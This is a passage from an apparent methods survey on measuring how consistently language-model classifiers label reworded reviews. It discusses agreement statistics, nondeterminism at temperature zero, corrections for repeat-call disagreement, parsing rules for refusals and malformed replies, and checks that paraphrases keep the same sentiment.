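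*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* uses AC1 to defend the quality of its rewrites. Annotators judged 81.8 percent of the rewritten claims consistent with the originals, but kappa was only 0.25. The paper attributes the low kappa largely to the uneven mix of answers and cites an AC1 of 0.71 as a sign of substantial agreement. However, annotators who answered at random with the same mix would reach an AC1 of about 0.58. The paper concludes more cautiously that the annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed.

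The word "substantial" comes from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, the same ratings from one pair of raters gave a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on that scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which is "substantial". Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply the scale to AC1, and they seem right, since AC1 is usually larger than kappa.

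### Raw agreement or kappa?

Gwet and the defenders of kappa disagree about what counts as chance. As Moons and Vandervieren report, Gwet objects that kappa treats every rating as if the rater might have assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when nearly all the subjects are alike. If 98 of 100 reviews are favorable, a classifier has few differences to detect, and a handful of odd labels can obscure them.

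For a rewording test, the choice between observed agreement and kappa depends on what the researcher wants to know. Observed agreement shows how often the wording changes the answer. Kappa measures how well the labels separate one review from another despite the rewording. Because kappa depends on the mix of reviews as well as the classifier, comparing kappas from datasets with different mixes is risky.

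Hejabi and colleagues reworded the instructions for 11 datasets, none of them about sentiment, and chose observed agreement over Fleiss' kappa because of the paradox. They warn that a model that always gives the same label would have high agreement, so they also report F1, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms. In their results, agreement could be high even when F1 was low. Before any further training, the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had an observed agreement of 85.1 percent on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 85.0 percent on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its average F1 was 77.9 on RTE but 11.5 on WiC.

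Chen and colleagues found that InternVL2-8B called all 2,409 items sarcastic in all three wordings of the basic question. Its observed agreement was therefore perfect, although only 43 percent of its answers were correct. They could not compute alpha for it, because when every label is the same, expected disagreement is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa fails in the same way. These undefined results are at least a sign that something is wrong, whereas AC1 comes out as a perfect 1.

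Researchers who report observed agreement can guard against such a model by also reporting how often each label occurs. Agreement for the rarer label alone, like the 56 percent above, would be even more informative. Jin and colleagues report several measures together. At least four answers matched in 75.9 percent of cases, pairwise agreement was 81 percent, and the average kappa was 0.56.

### Entropy and agreement within a class

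Errica and colleagues measure sensitivity by entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one label and highest when it is spread evenly. They average the model's probability for each label over all the wordings, giving $\bar p_c(x)$ for text $x$, and compute

$$S(x)=-\frac{1}{\ln L}\sum_c \bar p_c(x)\,\ln \bar p_c(x)$$

Dividing the entropy by $\ln L$, where $L$ is the number of labels, keeps the sensitivity between 0 and 1. The formula was applied to reworded instructions, but it works equally well for versions of a review. If the model returns only a label, $\bar p_c(x)$ is the share of versions given label $c$. With two labels, a unanimous set has a sensitivity of 0 and a 4 to 1 split has 0.72. The mean sensitivity is 0.058 in both the balanced and the lopsided test, so entropy, like observed agreement, does not account for the overall mix of labels.

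Sensitivity depends on how many labels the instruction allows, even if the model never uses the extra ones. The same 4 to 1 split has a sensitivity of 0.72 with two labels, 0.46 with three and 0.31 with five. The result also changes if researchers use probabilities instead of labels. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for every version of a review, rewording has had no effect, but the formula gives 0.88 because it also counts the model's uncertainty about each single version. Errica and colleagues largely avoided this problem by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model nearly always give the same answer to the same input.

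Their second measure, consistency, compares two texts $x$ and $x'$ that have the same correct label $y$:

$$C_y(x,x')=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_c\left|\bar p_c(x)-\bar p_c(x')\right|$$

Consistency measures how similarly a model labels two texts of the same class across rewrites, averaged over all pairs in the class. If one favorable review is labeled positive in all five versions and another in four of five, their consistency is 0.8. Unlike sensitivity, consistency requires reference labels. It can be low even when rewording never changes the model's labels. If a model labels half of the favorable reviews positive in every version and the other half negative in every version, its sensitivity is 0 and its consistency for that class is 0.5.

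Something like this happened when Errica and colleagues had Llama 3 sort texts from the Web of Science into seven classes. With their simplest prompt, sensitivity was 0.043, but consistency was 0.479. On CommitmentBank, an easier task with three classes, sensitivity was 0.018 and consistency was 0.956. A model that always gives the same answer has a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1, the values Errica and colleagues recommend aiming for, so these measures should be reported with accuracy.

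Errica and colleagues use the two measures to find the source of a problem. If sensitivity is above zero and consistency is high, the rewordings cause similar mistakes across the class, and the prompt needs revising. If consistency is low, the problem may be the classifier itself. This diagnosis doesn't carry over easily to reworded reviews. Their experiment used the same 30 instructions for every text, but each review has its own rewrites, so the third rewrite of one review has no particular relation to the third rewrite of another.

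### When the right label changes

All the measures so far treat a change of label as disagreement, even if the rewriter has reversed the opinion. The unrobustness score that Otmakhova and colleagues use in *FLUKE* compares correctness instead:

$$U=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|m_i-o_i\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs. For each pair, $o_i$ is 1 if the model labels the original correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $m_i$ is defined the same way for the modified text. The correct label can differ between the two texts. For example, changing "I would watch it again" to "I would not watch it again" changes the correct label from positive to negative.

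| Label for the original | Label for the rewrite | Counts as a flip? | Counts in $U$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | yes | no |
| positive | positive | no | yes |
| negative | positive | yes | no |
| negative | negative | no | yes |

The third row shows a weakness. The model is wrong both times, yet the score treats the pair as robust.

A classifier that always answers "positive" scores 0, the best possible result, if every rewrite preserves the correct label, but 100, the worst, if every rewrite reverses it. Including a few rewrites that reverse the label is therefore an easy way to detect a model whose answers don't depend on the text.

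The score depends on accurate labels for the modified texts. Otmakhova and colleagues had four people label each modified text without knowing the original label, and for sentiment they discarded texts that people called neutral. If a researcher reuses the original labels and a rewrite has reversed the opinion, the score counts a model's correct answer as a failure.

### The number of versions

The unanimous share depends on how many rewrites there are. Take the 100 reviews again and keep only some of the five versions of each, chosen at random. The classifier and all its labels stay the same, but on average the results change as follows:

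| Versions kept | Unanimous sets | Observed agreement | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 0.968 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 95.2% | 0.968 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 93.6% | 0.968 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 92.0% | 0.968 | 0.058 |

A set in which one version gets a different label looks unanimous if that version is left out, which happens 60 percent of the time when only two of the five versions are kept. Some of the 92 unanimous sets would probably split if the researcher added more versions. The expected value of observed agreement stays the same as long as the added rewrites are of the same kind, because it always measures how often a random pair of versions gets the same label.

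This makes some published figures hard to compare. Mammar Kouadri and colleagues' version sets averaged fewer than three texts. With ten rewrites per review, the same tools would probably have given inconsistent labels in more of the sets. Shroff used one rewrite per review, so the result is a flip rate, which can't be compared directly with the share of larger sets that received inconsistent labels.

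Entropy also rises with the number of wordings, though more and more slowly. Errica and colleagues settled on 30 after finding that adding more did not significantly change their results.

### How precise is the result?

A flip rate of 3 percent on 100 reviews, with one rewrite each, means three flips. Wilson's interval, a standard method for small percentages, gives a 95 percent range of about 1 to 8.5 percent. With 30 flips on 1,000 reviews, the range narrows to about 2 to 4 percent. So 100 reviews are too few to tell a model with a true flip rate of 2 percent from one with 6 percent.

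Versions of the same review are not independent, so adding rewrites is no substitute for adding reviews. Suppose that in all eight split sets of the 100-review example, the original's label differs from the one its four rewrites share. That makes 32 flips among 400 rewrites, or 8 percent. Treating the 400 pairs as independent gives a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, but the true margin is about 5.3 points because the 32 flips come from just eight originals.

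The usual remedy is to resample whole reviews, a form of bootstrapping:

1. Draw 100 version sets at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some sets appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the versions of each set together and compute the measure on the new sample.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

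For the 100-review example, observed agreement ranges from roughly 0.95 to 0.99 in both tests. Kappa ranges from about 0.89 to 0.98 in the balanced test and from about zero to 0.8 in the lopsided one. Only two reviews in the lopsided test are negative in every version, and about 13 percent of the resamples contain neither of them. In those resamples, kappa falls slightly below zero. The lopsided test's kappa of 0.54 is therefore very uncertain. Zec and colleagues had the same problem in their clinical trials, where the 95 percent interval around a kappa of 0.042 ran from −1 to 1.

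Resampling works poorly when there are very few flips. With three flips in 100 reviews, about 5 percent of the resamples contain none, and the range is 0 to 7 percent. With no flips, every resample gives zero, which would suggest complete certainty. In that case, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of reviews, or 3 percent for 100 reviews.

To compare two models, a researcher should test both on the same versions of the reviews and compute the difference between their scores in each resample. Reviews that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of this shared variation cancels out. The resulting range reflects uncertainty about which reviews were in the test, but not the choice of rewriter or a model's disagreement with itself when the same text is repeated.

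## How much disagreement would appear without any rewording?

Some of the flips in a rewording test would have happened without any rewording. To find out how many, a researcher has to call the model repeatedly with the same text and subtract the disagreement among those calls.

### Random draws and busy servers

A model's label is usually drawn at random according to the probability of each label, so these probabilities determine how often repeated calls disagree. If "positive" has a probability of 0.9 for some review and "negative" has 0.1, two calls give different labels 18 percent of the time. At 0.99 they differ only 2 percent of the time, and at 0.5 they differ half the time. Most disagreement between repeated calls therefore comes from reviews with probabilities near 0.5. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 might score "Oh great, another rainy day!" as slightly positive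 on one call and strongly negative on another.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because the software then always takes the most probable word. Answers can still vary because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts that number, it gets 0, but if it subtracts the enormous number from itself and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a server handles requests from many people in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The same request can get a different answer when the server is busier.

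The lab, an AI company, sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software is slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some tuning. People who use a model through a company's servers usually can't make this change themselves. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that at temperature zero "identical inputs may produce different outputs".

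One-word labels should vary less than long answers. All 1,000 answers about Feynman began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Beyond Reproducibility* also concludes that shorter answers are less affected. At temperature zero, a rounding difference can change a one-word label only if the two labels are almost equally probable.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, lose much of this advantage. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that tiny rounding differences early in the text can change a model's line of reasoning and its accuracy. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a study of data analysis by language models, found that GPT-5-mini doesn't accept any custom temperature.

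Temperature zero also changes what a rewording test measures. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.9 for a review and 0.6 for its rewrite. At temperature zero, both are labeled positive on nearly every call, so the test misses a large effect of wording. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the labels nearly always differ, even though the rewording changed the probability by only 0.02. *GYROval* cites Miller's similar warning that lowering the temperature may reduce random variation only by introducing bias. A sensible choice is the temperature at which people will use the classifier.

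### How often repeated calls disagree

Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), had eight small open models sort 4,000 short news texts into four topics. They ran the same prompt three times at a temperature of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B gave 97.7 percent of the texts the same label in all three runs, Llama 3 8B gave 87.8 percent, and five other models fell in between. The eighth, Olmo 3 7B, was consistent on only 34 percent, but missing labels probably explain most of that result, because just 38 percent of its replies contained usable JSON, the structured format the prompt required.

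If two of the three runs matched whenever the labels weren't unanimous, two calls to Qwen would disagree on about 1.5 percent of the texts, and two calls to Llama on about 8 percent. Even 1.5 percent is large compared with the 4 percent limit on the flip rate of a model with 98 percent accuracy.

Models change their answers to identical inputs more often when the task is harder. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three models labeled relations within arguments, and each gave the same label in all three runs for only 81 to 89 percent of the items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), seven open models labeled 100 texts from each of 14 studies, ten times per text at a temperature of 1.0. Labels generally changed more often in the harder studies. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B were the least stable, while the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models were much more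 stable. For only some of the models, the texts with unstable labels tended to be the ones that human annotators disagreed about.

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions on general knowledge ten times each. The table gives the share of questions on which a model chose the same answer at least nine times.

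| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

The small model got only about 62 to 65 percent of these questions right, so it was probably guessing on many of them. It would likely answer more consistently on film reviews.

At higher temperatures, repeating the same prompt can produce as much disagreement as rewording it. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade other models' answers. Across five identical runs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 at a temperature just above zero but only 0.39 at 0.7. Rewording the instructions at the near-zero temperature gave an average kappa of 0.40 in their breakdown by task and model (their text also gives 0.24). If they had tested rewordings at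 0.7 and never repeated a prompt, they could easily have blamed the wording for disagreement that would have appeared anyway.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) more clearly separates the effect of rewording from run-to-run variation at temperature zero. Repeating a labeling prompt unchanged gave the same label for 93 to 97 percent of the items, with kappas of 0.90 to 0.95. Rewording the prompt lowered kappa to about 0.7.

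### Subtracting the repeat disagreement

Let $p$ be the probability that the model labels the original positive and $q$ the probability that it labels the rewrite positive. There are two labels and one call for each text. The labels differ if the original comes out positive and the rewrite negative, or the other way round:

$$D_{\text{reworded}}=p(1-q)+q(1-p)=p+q-2pq$$

Two calls on the original disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two calls on the rewrite with probability $2q(1-q)$. The average is the repeat disagreement for the pair:

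$$D_{\text{repeat}}=p(1-p)+q(1-q)=p+q-p^2-q^2$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$D_{\text{reworded}}-D_{\text{repeat}}=p^2-2pq+q^2=(p-q)^2$$

If the model gives the original a certain label with probability $p=0.9$ and gives the rewrite that same label with probability $q=0.6$, the two texts get different labels 42 percent of the time. Two runs on the same text would disagree 33 percent of the time (0.09 + 0.24), averaged over the original and the rewrite, so more than three quarters of the disagreements would have appeared without any rewording. The other 9 percentage points are the square of the difference between 0.9 and 0.6.

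The researcher has to run both the original and the rewrite more than once. If the probabilities are 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for the rewrite, repeating only the original gives a repeat disagreement of 18 percent and a corrected figure of 0.24, which is far too high. If the probabilities are reversed, the model's answers to the original disagree 48 percent of the time and the corrected figure is −0.06, which would wrongly suggest that rewording made the model more consistent.

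The formula also assumes that the calls are independent. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial models partly because these may store and reuse earlier answers. If a server did that, identical requests would always get the same answer, and the test would count all the noise as an effect of wording. A separate problem is that the server's load may change between the originals and the rewrites, and sending the calls in random order helps with this.

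Because the result is a square, an average of 0.04 over a whole test could mean that rewording completely reversed the label of 4 percent of the reviews, or that it moved the probability of "positive" by 20 percentage points for every review. The repeated labels for individual reviews can help tell these cases apart. If the provider reveals the probabilities of the label words, a researcher can compute $(p-q)^2$ for each pair almost directly, without many repeats.

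### Estimating the difference from a few calls

Usually $p$ and $q$ are unknown and must be estimated from a limited number of calls. Caspar Oesterheld described a way to do this in a blog post about whether consistency can measure how well models reason about philosophy. He had models rate written critiques on a scale from 0 to 1, then rate slightly reworded versions. Models wrote the 398 rewrites and he approved them by hand. Unlike most of the experiments above, this one reworded the text being judged, as a sentiment test does.

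Oesterheld wanted the squared difference between a model's mean score for a critique, $E[X]$, and its mean score for the rewrite, $E[Y]$. The obvious method is to average the scores from $n$ calls on each version and square the difference between the two averages. This is too high on average, since random errors make the averages differ even when the true means are equal, and squaring prevents positive and negative errors from canceling out. The expected excess is the variance of the two averages, so his estimator subtracts it:

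$$\widehat{(E[X]-E[Y])^2}=(\bar X-\bar Y)^2-\frac{s_X^2+s_Y^2}{n}$$

Here $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ are the average scores, and $s_X^2$ and $s_Y^2$ are the variances estimated from the same calls. Estimating the variances requires at least two calls on each version, and Oesterheld used 20 to 40. He chose the squared difference between the means because he thinks the absolute difference has no unbiased estimator.

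For sentiment labels, count "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 0. Then $E[X]$ is $p$, $E[Y]$ is $q$, and the naive estimate from one call on each version is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. In the example with 0.9 and 0.6, this estimate averages 0.42, the raw disagreement. It averages 0.123 with ten calls on each version and 0.101 with 30, slightly above the true value of 0.09. Oesterheld's estimator averages 0.09 with two or more calls on each version. It gives the same result as comparing every call on the original with every call on the rewrite and subtracting the average repeat disagreement.

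The estimate for a single pair can be negative. For example, if the original and the rewrite are each classified as positive in seven of ten runs, the estimate is about −0.05. Researchers should keep negative values when averaging over reviews, because changing them to zero would make the average too high again.

Oesterheld also divides the result by the variance of the model's scores over the whole dataset. Otherwise a model could look consistent just by giving everything nearly the same score. Suppose rewording shifts a model's scores by 0.05, a squared difference of 0.0025. If its scores for different reviews have a standard deviation of 0.3, the ratio is about 0.03. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, the ratio is 1, and rewording a review changes its score as much as scores typically vary between reviews. Kappa addresses the same problem for labels. Oesterheld points out that his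 version has a weakness, which is that a model that often gives scores of exactly 0 or 1 gets a better result because its variance is large, even though extreme scores may make it easier to be consistent.

### JudgeSense

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 models as judges on a benchmark of 880 items in four tasks. Each judge saw each item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. They subtracted agreement between identical prompts from agreement between differently worded ones, so a negative result means rewording lowered agreement.

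| Task | Possible answers | Judges included | Mean change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 |
| Say whether a statement is factually correct | Yes or no | 24 | −0.057 |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 20 | −0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | −0.034 |

They treated changes smaller than 0.02 as unimportant, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. After they allowed for the tendency of models from one company to behave alike, only the changes in coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded the threshold. Much of the large change in coherence came from the five-point scale. When they reduced the ratings to high and low, the change was −0.074. Using five labels would probably affect a sentiment test in the same way.

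JudgeSense tests the effect of rewording the instruction while keeping the input the same. For example, it changes "Is this statement factually correct?" to "Is the following statement accurate?" The design would easily work for reworded reviews, with an original and a rewritten review in place of the two instructions.

Nearly all the judges ran at temperature zero, yet agreement between identical prompts ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 across combinations of judge and task. On the yes-or-no task it ranged from 0.85 to 1.00. Bellibatlu and colleagues left out combinations below 0.90 because noise can hide the effect of wording. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on coherence both directly and through an agent harness. The harness sent items in batches of fifty, and they couldn't set the temperature in it. Agreement between identical prompts was 0.998 in the direct test and 0.684 through the harness, while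 agreement between reworded prompts was 0.792 and 0.560. The gap between identical and reworded prompts, which is the measured effect of rewording, therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124.

They explain that a noisy judge already agrees with itself less, so its agreement has less room to fall. The formula suggests more precisely that, although the subtraction removes the repeat disagreement, noise can also bring $p$ and $q$ closer together, which makes $(p-q)^2$ itself smaller. A corrected score is therefore specific to the temperature and software that produced it.

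### Replies without a label

A model may also return a paragraph, an apology or a refusal instead of a label. If the scoring program accepts only a single word, it can record a disagreement even though the model's classification of the review hasn't changed.

In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) gave five small models 150 prompts, including 30 sentiment items, and five rewordings of each, at temperature zero. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or choice, only about 22 percent of the replies to reworded versions contained the correct one. They report that the other 78 percent or so were outside the set of allowed answers. The two figures add up to 100 percent, which leaves no replies with a valid but wrong label, so the 78 percent probably includes some ordinary mistakes. Liu and Meng reworded the prompts, so the problem may be much rarer when the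 instruction stays fixed and only the review changes.

Maiti and Chowdhury's news experiment shows that the parsing rule can greatly affect measured agreement. They also reworded their instruction in three ways, one of which cut the share of Qwen2.5-7B's replies with usable JSON from 98.6 to 31.2 percent. One broken reply gave the correct topic but left the brackets off a list that followed it. When they searched the replies for a topic name and ignored the format, the labels under the original and reworded instructions matched for 94.1 percent of the texts. A strict rule that counted every missing JSON object as a disagreement would have put agreement at no more than 31.1 percent.

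In an invented sentiment test with 1,000 pairs, each an original text and its rewrite, the model gives both texts the same label in 900 pairs and different labels in 40. In another 50 pairs, one reply has no usable label, and in the remaining 10, neither reply has one.

| Rule for replies without a label | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Leave out the pair | 4.3% |
| Count the pair as a disagreement | 10.0% |
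| Treat "no label" as a third label | 9.0% |
| Search the text for a label, and find matching ones in all 60 pairs | 4.0% |

None of these rules is always right. Leaving pairs out can hide an effect of the wording, because the rewrite may have stopped the model from answering. If "no label" counts as a third label, a model that refused every request would be rated perfectly consistent. A text search can misread a reply such as "I would not call this review positive."

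Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude refusals, reasoning that a refusing model has made no judgment, but count malformed answers as disagreements. This choice matters for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave 583 usable answers, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies in 1,000 calls about the relevance of medical passages. Depending on what the missing answers would have been, its agreement across the two wordings could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746. Malformed replies also made up 33 percent of replies under one wording and 12 percent under the other, so the researchers don't treat the model's result as evidence about wording.

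### Minimum controls

A rewording test needs at least these controls:

1. **Repeated calls.** Call the model at least twice on every version, including the original, in random order and with the same settings. For 1,000 reviews with four rewrites each, this means 10,000 calls instead of 5,000.
2. **A fixed instruction.** Keep the names of the labels fixed too. When *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* replaced label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions, kappa fell to between 0.55 and 0.57, lower than after an ordinary rewording.
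3. **Several instructions as a check.** Run the whole test again with a few other instructions, and compare the corrected results. If rewording the reviews costs 0.02 in agreement under one instruction and 0.08 under another, neither figure describes the model in general. Check that the answers mean the same thing under each instruction. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense in which one instruction reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so judges that answered correctly both times appeared inconsistent.
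4. **A declared parsing rule.** Decide before the test what counts as a label and what happens to refusals and other unusable replies. Report how many there were for originals and rewrites separately, and give the flip rate with these pairs left out and with all of them counted as disagreements.

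## Does the rewritten review still express the same sentiment?

Repeated calls show how much of a flip rate is due to chance, but not how much is due to label drift. To measure label drift, a researcher has to check the rewrites themselves, and some common checks often miss a changed opinion.

### How rewrites go wrong

Synonym substitution replaces individual words in a review. Back-translation translates the review into another language and back into English, usually with a translation program. In a model paraphrase, a language model rewords the whole review. A targeted edit changes one feature of the grammar or style, for example by making a sentence formal. Each method can distort the reviewer's opinion in its own way.

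| Method | Before | After | Effect on the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | The story is simple and touching. | The story is simplistic and touching. | A mild word became a criticism |
| Back-translation | I can't recommend it enough. | I can't really recommend it. | An idiom got lost, and with it the praise |
| Model paraphrase | The acting is not bad. | The acting is good. | Faint praise became plain praise |
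| Grammatical edit | The film is better than the book. | The book is better than the film. | The comparison turned around |
| Style edit | The last fight is sick. | The last fight is distasteful. | Slang praise became a complaint |

Whether a rewrite changes the correct answer depends on how many labels there are. With two labels, "not bad" and "good" are both positive, so the rewrite in the third row doesn't change the answer. With three, some readers would call "not bad" neutral, and for them the correct answer would change.

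Rewording a whole text can also remove its verdict. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a paraphrasing model to change a classifier's label and listed rewrites it generated during training. One original text says the film *Safe Conduct*, "however ambitious and well-intentioned", fails to entertain. One rewrite stopped after "well-intentioned", which left only the praise. Another dropped "fails to", and a third said the film "fails to fail".

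These rewrites are adversarial, meaning that the rewriter tries many edits and keeps the ones that change the classifier's label. An ordinary rewriter doesn't see the classifier's answers. An adversarial search will find edits that expose a weakness in the classifier, but it will also find edits that reverse the review's opinion, because those change the label too. The rate at which adversarial edits change a review's sentiment is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary paraphrases do.

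### What similarity scores measure

Researchers can check a rewrite with little computation by comparing its embedding with that of the original review. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match, and it is 1 when they point the same way. The researcher discards every rewrite that scores below a chosen threshold, which Roth and colleagues set at 0.8.

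BERTScore makes the comparison word by word. It computes an embedding for each word (or piece of a word) in its context. If the original has $m$ words with embeddings $x_i$ and the rewrite has $n$ words with embeddings $y_j$, then

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max_j \cos(x_i,y_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\max_i \cos(x_i,y_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$R$ matches each word of the original with the closest word in the rewrite, $P$ does the reverse, and $F$ combines the two.

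Because $P$ is an average over all the words, it can easily miss a reversed opinion. Suppose a 20-word rewrite differs from the original only by an added "not". If the best match for "not" is 0.60 and the other 19 words have matches of 0.98, $P$ is 0.961. If a faithful rewrite instead replaces five of 20 words with synonyms that each have a match of 0.85, and the other 15 stay at 0.98, $P$ is only 0.948. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore keep the reversed review and reject the faithful one. These numbers are invented, and in practice "not" also changes the embeddings of the words around it. Still, the problem gets worse as reviews get longer.

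Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, found sentiment shifts in rewrites with high BERTScores. They had GPT, Llama and an older paraphrasing model called Pegasus reword news items about COVID-19 and statements by politicians. They then ran a sentiment model on both versions and computed

$$S=(P_h-N_h)-(P_l-N_l)$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the positive and negative scores, $h$ is the human-written text and $l$ is the language model's rewrite. For GPT's rewrites of the COVID-19 items, $S$ was larger than 0.5 in either direction for 6.86 percent of the texts and larger than 1 for 0.45 percent. A shift of more than 1 always means that the balance of sentiment changed sign, because each bracket lies between −1 and 1. Das and Dodge consider a change of sign more likely than not above 0.5, but a text that goes from 0.9 to 0.3 also passes that mark and is still positive.

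In one of their examples, the original warned readers about hoaxes and misinformation, while Llama's rewrite was about verifying accuracy and called the advice an "essential tip". Amazon's sentiment service gave the original a negative score of 0.58 and a positive score of 0.01. It gave the rewrite a negative score of 0.08 and a positive score of 0.21.

No people judged the sentiment in this experiment, so some of the shifts may come from the sentiment model. The word "hoax", rather than the message, may have changed its prediction, which is the kind of weakness a rewording test is meant to find. The 6.86 percent may therefore include both real changes in sentiment and the model's sensitivity to wording. Either way, a high BERTScore did not guarantee that the sentiment model would classify both versions the same way.

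Similarity and sentiment are also only loosely connected in rewritten financial sentences. In *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences*, Llinas and Chrisochoides (2026) had two models rewrite 1,025 synthetic sentences in three ways, to simplify them for a language-processing method designed for quantum computers. They measured similarity with MeaningBERT, which runs from 0 to 100, and used FinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial text, to check whether each rewrite still got the original's label. The last column shows how many sentences had a similarity of at least 60, got the right FinBERT label and could be parsed by their grammar software.

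| Rewriter and task | Mean similarity | FinBERT label matches | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, shorten | 65.0 | 83% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, simplify the grammar | 69.5 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, split into short sentences | 90.3 | 85% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, shorten | 62.1 | 81% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, simplify the grammar | 68.1 | 84% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, split into short sentences | 91.0 | 89% | 68% |

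When GPT-4.1-mini split sentences instead of simplifying them, similarity rose by about 21 points, but the share of matching labels fell by two points. In one example, simplification changed the description of a stock market from "performing exceptionally well" to "performing well". Both versions are positive, so comparing labels would not reveal the weaker wording.

The 81 to 89 percent figures don't measure how often the rewrites preserved the label, because FinBERT can mislabel a faithful rewrite and would probably mislabel some of the untouched sentences too. FinBERT also did worse on neutral sentences than on positive and negative ones. The rewrites cut or split the text much more than an ordinary paraphrase would, though they are not adversarial.

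### Entailment and model judges

An entailment check tests whether a reader who accepts one text would have to accept the other. It can catch a weakened opinion if the researcher runs it in both directions. Rewriting "I loved every minute" as "I liked it" passes the check from original to rewrite but fails it in reverse, because liking something does not entail loving every minute of it.

Roth and colleagues used a weaker check, which rejected a rewrite if a model gave at least a 20 percent probability that it contradicted the original. A rewrite that only weakens the original opinion doesn't contradict it, so it can pass. One original reported that net sales "decreased" to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million. In the rewrite, sales "were limited to" the lower figure, and the classifier changed its label from negative to neutral. Readers can still see the fall by comparing the two figures,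 but they may miss it if they rely on the verb.

Requiring two-way entailment excludes rewrites that leave out an unimportant detail, such as the name of a minor actor, even if the verdict is the same. A test that uses only the remaining rewrites may find little disagreement because they tend to stay close to the original wording.

A researcher can also ask a language model whether two texts express the same opinion. This is more flexible because the question can be about the overall verdict rather than every fact. However, the judge may make the same mistakes as the classifier. In the extreme case, the model under test screens its own rewrites and discards any that it labels differently from the original. The flip rate would then be close to zero however inconsistent the model is, because the only flips left would come from the model labeling the same text differently when run again. Llinas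 and Chrisochoides could reasonably use FinBERT as a filter because they were preparing data for a different model, but that filter would ruin a consistency test of FinBERT itself. Using a judge from another company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because models trained on similar text may make mistakes on the same reviews.

### How well automatic checks match human judgment

*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic filters with people. Its framework, AUGMENT, instructs a rewriter to make one specific kind of change at a time, then checks whether the rewriter followed the instruction, whether the meaning is similar, and whether a real user could plausibly write the result. It checks meaning with similarity scores, including BERTScore, and plausibility by comparing the perplexity of the original and the rewrite. Perplexity measures how poorly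 a language model predicts a text.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 rewrote passages from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and human annotators judged 4,452 of the rewritten passages. The researchers chose the filters' thresholds to match these judgments as closely as possible, so the filters may do worse on new material.

| Kind of rewrite | Share of rewrites passed by the filter that people also accepted | Share of rewrites accepted by people that the filter passed |
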